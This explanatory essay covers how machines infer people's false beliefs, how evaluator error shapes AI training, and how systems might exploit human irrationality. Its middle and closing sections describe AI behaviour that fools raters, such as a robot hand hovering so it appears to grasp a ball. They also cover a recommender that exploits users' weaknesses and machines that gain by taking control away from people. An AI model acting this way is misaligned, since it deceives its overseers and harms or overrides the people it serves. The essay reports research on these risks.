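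These tests are a weak guide to whether a machine can *find* a mistaken belief, because the user has already stated it. A program that only repeated the user's words would get full marks. But to help the woman, a machine has to distinguish what is true from what she thinks, and the errors show how easily it can substitute the truth for her belief.

### Corrections that people miss

A machine that notices a false statement still has to say so. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven language models do this in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B. The researchers turned exam questions into 2,685 false statements. In some prompts, they asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or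 a professor asked for academic papers about it.

The student and the professor state the falsehood but don't ask about it. Correcting it is harder than answering "is this true?", and most of the models objected less often. It is still easier than finding an assumption that the user never states. The study cites other work on that problem, including a 2025 paper by Guo, Xu and Ritter whose title begins "How to protect yourself from 5G radiation?" The question makes little sense unless 5G radiation is dangerous, but someone could ask it without ever saying so.

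Across all the models and languages, 65.3 per cent of the replies to students and professors contained some objection to the false statement. In the other third, the model helped the user look for material on a false claim without correcting it. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the claim was wrong. The rest objected indirectly, for instance by calling it an "oversimplification". In 29.4 per cent of all replies, the model mixed an objection with praise or agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 60.1 per cent of the time. Models objected less when the user said that the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

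To test how such replies affect readers, the researchers recruited 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' writing in those languages did not always sound natural. Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each. English and German speakers reliably moved towards the truth only when they were told plainly that a statement was wrong. Even then, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7 per cent of the time after reading the replies, and German speakers 43.8 per cent, compared with about 29 per cent for both groups when the objections were indirect.

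By contrast, only replies that began with agreement and then objected indirectly had a significant effect on Chinese speakers. This result may not hold up in a larger sample, because with four kinds of reply and three languages, each combination had only about 25 people if the groups were equal. The participants were also paid for their attention, and real students might read less carefully. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any objection.

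Starting each reply with the words "Wait a minute" made models object more often. In English, some models then objected as often as they did when users asked directly whether a statement was true. But the words also led models to object to some true statements.

Contradicting a false statement also requires less than finding a false belief, because a model can detect that a sentence is wrong without inferring anything about the user, who may have copied it from a website to check it. None of these tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well contradict false statements more often and more clearly.

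### Reasons people give for their rules

Language could help most with principles when people say what their rules are for. If the woman says, "I buy from the family shop to keep the owner in business," the machine no longer has to guess the purpose from years of shopping trips. It can find out that the owner is rich and tell her so. To judge the rule, it then only has to contradict a false statement or point out a fact that she had not connected with her rule. But she may reply that she also likes the conversation, and perhaps neither she nor the machine can tell whether that was always one of her reasons or she has just thought of it.

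If someone states a principle and gives no reason for it, the machine has no fact to check. A language model can still produce a verdict, because its training text includes many examples of people criticising one another's principles. That verdict would reflect what people commonly think of such principles, and those people may be wrong.

None of these experiments tests whether a machine can detect a mistaken principle of this kind. The simulated pupils come closest, since someone could follow a rule like "take the smaller digit from the larger" for years without putting it into words, and some models worked out such rules from a single wrong answer. But in arithmetic everyone agrees which rules are wrong, and a test of everyday principles would need some other standard. Researchers could ask people to write down their reasons when they adopt a rule, such as a monthly donation or a ban on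 work emails at weekends. Years later, the researchers could give a language model only a record of what those people do and say, and test whether it identifies the rules that no longer fit the reasons people gave.

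## When person and machine disagree, which one is mistaken

A program that looks for false beliefs compares what a person seems to believe with its own information, and reports a false belief wherever the two differ. This worked in the mazes and simulated flats because the researchers had built those worlds and could give the program correct information about them. On a real street, the program's information may be wrong.

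### Last month's opening hours

Suppose the machine downloaded the grocer's hours last month, and the owner has since started opening on Wednesday afternoons. The woman knows this and walks to the shop. The machine still lists the shop as closed, so it repeats the earlier calculation and reports a 56 per cent chance that she holds a false belief. It is right that she probably thinks the shop is open, but it judges that belief false only because its hours are out of date.

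To avoid this, the machine has to jointly infer whether the shop is open and whether she thinks it is. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance to its information about the shop's hours being wrong. She has a 20 per cent chance of thinking the shop is open if it is closed, as before, and a 90 per cent chance if it is open. Averaged over her possible preferences, the chance that she walks there is 50 per cent if she thinks it is open and 10 per cent if she doesn't.

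| The shop is | She thinks it is | Probability before the walk | Chance that she walks there | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | open | 18% | 0.5 | 43% |
| closed | closed | 72% | 0.1 | 35% |
| open | open | 9% | 0.5 | 22% |
| open | closed | 1% | 0.1 | under 1% |

The probability that she is mistaken is now 44 per cent, and the probability that the machine is mistaken has risen from 10 to 22 per cent, because her walk is evidence about the shop as well as about her. It is stronger evidence about the shop if she lives next door. Suppose she would then think the shop open only 5 per cent of the time when it is closed, and 98 per cent of the time when it is open. After the same walk, there is a 14 per cent chance that she is mistaken and a 31 per cent chance that the machine is, so the machine should check the shop's hours before it corrects her.

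This joint inference requires information about how often the machine's data go out of date, how closely this person's beliefs follow the facts, and whether the two share a source. If both rely on the same old website, their agreement is no reason to trust either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about learning what people want. When part of the situation is hidden, the result depends on how accurately the program estimates the hidden part.

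Sometimes no amount of watching can separate an error in the person from an error in the machine's picture of the world. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and who misperceives some of the results. Let u be the chance that the person sees a success as a success, and v the chance that they mistake a failure for a success. An option that really succeeds with probability μ will then seem to succeed with probability

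ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose the grocer's is open 60 per cent of the time, but the woman remembers half of her wasted trips as good ones. To her, it seems to be open 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80 per cent of the time. She will choose exactly as a woman with a perfect memory would if the shop really were open 80 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only her choices, and doesn't know how often the shop is open, can never tell the two women apart. In simulations of up to 800 choices, standard statistical classifiers did no better than chance. An observer who could also see whether the shop was open would eventually be able to tell which woman was which.

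Biechy and colleagues show that a machine can detect one kind of bias by deliberately making an option fail. Some people discount bad results more heavily the more they already trust an option. After several failures in a row, they keep choosing it, while an unbiased person gives it up. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two almost completely. But the test can be useless for misperceptions that don't depend on what the person already believes. It also works by giving the unbiased person a false belief about the option. Biechy and colleagues think that real users would not tolerate 16 failures in a row, and that machines should never fabricate results. They would allow tests only when people consent and the stakes are low, and they say that any such system must allow for the possibility that the user is right.

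### The owner's key

Now suppose the machine's hours are correct and the shop is closed. The woman knows this, but the owner has given her a key, so she lets herself in, takes what she needs and leaves the money on the counter. Her beliefs match every fact on the machine's list, but the machine still infers that she has made a mistake, because in its model nobody can get groceries from a closed shop. Allowing for out-of-date hours doesn't help. The machine would need to consider that she knows something missing from its model, but that hypothesis is hard to use because it fits almost anything she might do.

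If a person keeps getting good results from a choice the machine considers mistaken, the person evidently knows something the machine doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether people's decisions predict outcomes better than the machine's data alone would allow. The test pairs cases that are nearly identical in the data but that experts may have treated differently, then randomly swaps the experts' decisions within pairs many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the experts probably used information that is not in the data.

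In an invented example, ten pairs of patients have matching records. Doctors admitted one patient from each pair and sent the other home, and it later turned out that exactly one of the two had needed a bed. Doctors who knew only what was in the records would admit the right patient in about five pairs. They would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. They found strong evidence that the physicians were using information missing from the nine inputs to a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. A machine can therefore be right more often than a person and still be wrong to treat every disagreement as the person's mistake. The test could help a hospital decide how far to trust its doctors, but it needs many decisions with known outcomes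 and doesn't show which of them relied on private knowledge.

Economists who look for mistakes face the same obstacle, since they usually don't know what the decision makers wanted or knew. They can therefore detect systematic errors only under certain conditions, which *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out for decisions such as hiring or pretrial release.

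### When the machine has seen more

Sometimes the machine has information that the person lacks. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' work, and the raters may not see everything that a system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball.

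*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates a 2024 result by Lang and others about how large such errors must be to matter. A behaviour's evaluation error is its apparent value minus its real value. A worse behaviour can appear better only if its error exceeds the better behaviour's error by more than the difference in their real values. Suppose that grasping the ball is worth 10 but appears to be worth 8, because the hand partly hides the ball, while hovering in front of the ball is worth 0 but appears to be worth 9. The errors are −2 and +9. Hovering looks better because its error is 11 higher, which is more than the 10 it loses in real value.

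Training can make the problem worse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system will end up reporting what the evaluator would believe. Evaluators may also be wrong about what a system can do. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's beliefs about a system's abilities change which behaviour they prefer, and training on those preferences can produce worse behaviour. Its evidence is a proof, simulations and a study in which the researchers shifted people's beliefs and found that their preferences shifted too. The researchers did not train a system end to end on human ratings.

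### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for the evaluator's false beliefs. If an evaluator praises a hovering robot hand because they think it has grasped a ball, the praise is evidence that they value grasping, so the machine should learn to grasp.

They describe each piece of work by its features, such as whether a computer program runs or contains a security hole. Each feature has a strength in the work and a worth to the evaluator:

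true value = sum of (actual strength × worth)

feedback = sum of (strength the evaluator believes in × worth)

Each thing is worth the same in both lines. A machine that knows what the evaluator believed can use the feedback to work out what each thing is worth, then apply that to what really happened. Here is a simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, with invented scores.

| Program | What it is really like | What the evaluator believes | Feedback |
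|---|---|---|---|
| A | runs, no hole | runs, no hole | 3 |
| B | runs, has a hole | runs, no hole | 3 |
| C | runs, has a hole | runs, has a hole | −5 |

A machine that sees only A and B, and ignores the evaluator's beliefs, will conclude that security holes do no harm. A machine that takes the beliefs into account will conclude that running is worth 3 and that it has learned nothing about holes. Their worth could be −8, or it could be +8. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the true values that the machine could make without contradicting any of the feedback:

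ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

V is the set of worths the machine initially treats as possible. Ker(E) contains the changes in worth that would leave all the feedback the same, and Λ converts changes in worth into changes in the true value of the work.

Program C removes the ambiguity. Running and having a hole are together worth −5, so a hole is worth −8, and program B is really worth −5 despite its good score. A belief model with no ambiguity is called *complete*. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the features of everything the machine might produce can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator believed were present on the various occasions. The evaluator can miss most security holes, as long as they sometimes think they have found one. Even a false alarm would be enough, since it would reveal how much they dislike holes.

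Prior knowledge can sometimes replace missing feedback. In another of their examples, a girl called Alice rates stories, none of which are scary. If the machine starts from the premise that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it can still infer how she feels about scariness. This premise is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and if it is wrong, so is the conclusion about Alice.

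### A model that is good enough

Nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré also give a weaker condition, called *covering*. A substitute model covers the evaluator's true model if, whatever the evaluator values, some choice of worths in the substitute gives the same feedback and the same true values. If the substitute is also complete, any choice of worths that fits the feedback gives the right values.

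Suppose the evaluator thinks only in terms of "faults", while the machine distinguishes leaked passwords from other faults. The machine can still represent the evaluator's view by treating both kinds as equally bad. But a more detailed model can leave more ambiguity. If the evaluator has only ever noticed leaked passwords, the machine can't tell how bad the other faults are unless it assumes in advance that all faults are equally bad.

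Lang and Forré suggest building such models by using a large AI system's internal representation of its work as the record of what really happened. A second version of the system would represent what the evaluator believes. This could be the same system instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable one. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, since a system that can imitate what people say may not represent things internally as people do.

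Lang and Forré prove their results and illustrate them with small examples, but report no experiments. The theory assumes that what people value is a weighted sum of features, that the machine has the evaluator's exact feedback, and that the machine's record is correct. If a system's record wrongly listed its code as safe, the system would "correct" an evaluator who had found a real flaw, much as the machine with the old opening hours corrects the woman.

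A much simpler correction uses only the evaluator's error rates. If an evaluator approves 90 per cent of good work and 30 per cent of bad work, and it approves 60 per cent of a system's work, then half of the system's work is good. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) used estimated error rates to adjust the rewards for systems that operate computers. The three scores of a single model trained for all operating systems rose from 0.129 to 0.144, from 0.383 to 0.403 and from 0.385 to 0.399. These gains are small, and the evaluator was another AI model, so they show little about human beliefs.

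### Acting, asking or keeping quiet

A machine that can't be sure who is mistaken still has to decide what to do. Suppose it could cancel the woman's trip and order from the supermarket. If she is mistaken about the shop, this is worth 10 to her, and if she isn't, it costs her 15. Doing nothing counts as 0. With a 0.56 chance that she is mistaken, acting is worth

0.56 × 10 − 0.44 × 15 = −1.0

If the machine asks first, at a cost of 1 for the interruption, and her answer settles the matter, it will act only when she is mistaken:

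0.56 × 10 − 1 = 4.6

With these figures, asking is the best choice whenever the chance that she is mistaken is between 10 and 93 per cent. Below that range the machine should leave her alone, and above it the machine should act without taking up her time with a question. Allowing for the possibility that the machine's hours are out of date lowers the chance that she is mistaken to 44 per cent, which makes acting worth −4.1 and asking 3.4. If the machine mentions that its hours are a month old, she can also correct the machine.

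Asking her is much less useful if she is likely to defend her rule whether or not it is mistaken. Suppose the machine again assigns a probability of 0.56 to her rule about the family shop being mistaken. She will always defend the rule if it is sound, and nine times out of ten if it is mistaken. Asking then leads to a correction only 5.6 per cent of the time, so its expected benefit is 0.56, less than the 1 subtracted for asking. If she defends the rule, the chance that it is mistaken falls to 53 per cent, which is too low for the machine to act on, so with these figures it should say nothing.

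The figures are also harder to justify for a rule than for a belief. If she thinks the shop is open and finds it locked, she and the machine will both count the trip as wasted. But if the machine persuades her to give up her rule, it may count a gain of 10 where she sees a loss, depending on which sense of "mistaken" it uses. More precise probabilities would not settle that disagreement.

### What a system can do with someone's errors

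A machine that isn't trying to help people could use the same inferences to exploit them. The woman who thinks tails is due after six heads would pay up to 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. Someone who knows this can sell her the ticket for 54 cents, though it is worth 50, without knowing what she wants the money for.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system is most dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities but not their values. A system that has learned only people's values has to offer them something they value to achieve its goals, whereas one that has learned only their irrationalities can achieve its goals only by exploiting those irrationalities.

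They simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and aims to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, and five are tricks such as cliffhangers. If D is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and T is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

chance of watching to the end = e^(−D² − T²)

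value to the user = 10 − 100 × D²

A negative value means the user would have been better off doing something else. Suppose one video has D² = 0.05 and T² = 0.6. The user has a 52 per cent chance of finishing it and gains 5. The system will instead choose a video with D² = 0.15 and T² = 0.1, which the user has a 78 per cent chance of finishing, even though the user loses 5.

Across 150 simulated users, a system that modelled both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of the videos, and the videos' average value to them was about −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, but the average value was about +3. A system that modelled only the users' weaknesses did the most harm at first, and one that modelled only their tastes did the least.

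The simulation is better evidence about the system's goal than about its knowledge. Every system that tried to maximise viewing harmed its users, including one that started out knowing nothing about them, and their scores all approached −2.4 as they learned. Gorman and Armstrong also assumed from the start that tricks give users no value. They conclude that machines should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and deducing the values. But they accept that behaviour doesn't reveal values without further assumptions, so this safer approach may not be possible.

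In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if people don't act in their own best interests, a machine that serves those interests perfectly will do better by taking control away from them. It then matters a great deal how the machine separates their values from their errors. When the grocer's is open half the time, the woman's rule brings her groceries worth 5 on average, and always going to the supermarket would bring her 6. A machine that classes her loyalty as an error will always send her to the supermarket. If that classification is right, she gains 1. If she values the loyalty at 3 a trip, her rule is worth 8 and the machine leaves her 2 worse off. By the theorem, her behaviour alone can't show whether the loyalty is a value or an error.

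### The harm of taking mistakes at face value

A machine that never looks for people's errors will treat those errors as wishes, which is a reason to build machines that do look for them, despite the danger of exploitation. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment in which researchers found that people were clicking on links because they couldn't find what they were looking for, which the researchers called "negative engagement". A system that took those clicks as a sign of satisfaction would make the information harder to find.

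The same can happen to someone who discounts bad news. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, learners with this bias often settled permanently on a worse option, and after 1,000 choices they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased learners. A machine that treated their choices as their preferences would keep offering them the worse option.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further, defining a machine as overriding someone's preferences whenever it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves them badly. Since the definition has no neutral default, failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. They admit that it leaves out self-determination. By this standard, a neighbour who knows the shop is closed and says nothing overrides the woman's preferences, and so does one who locks her in her house to save her the walk. Most people would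 think the second neighbour much worse, though the first still let her make a wasted trip.
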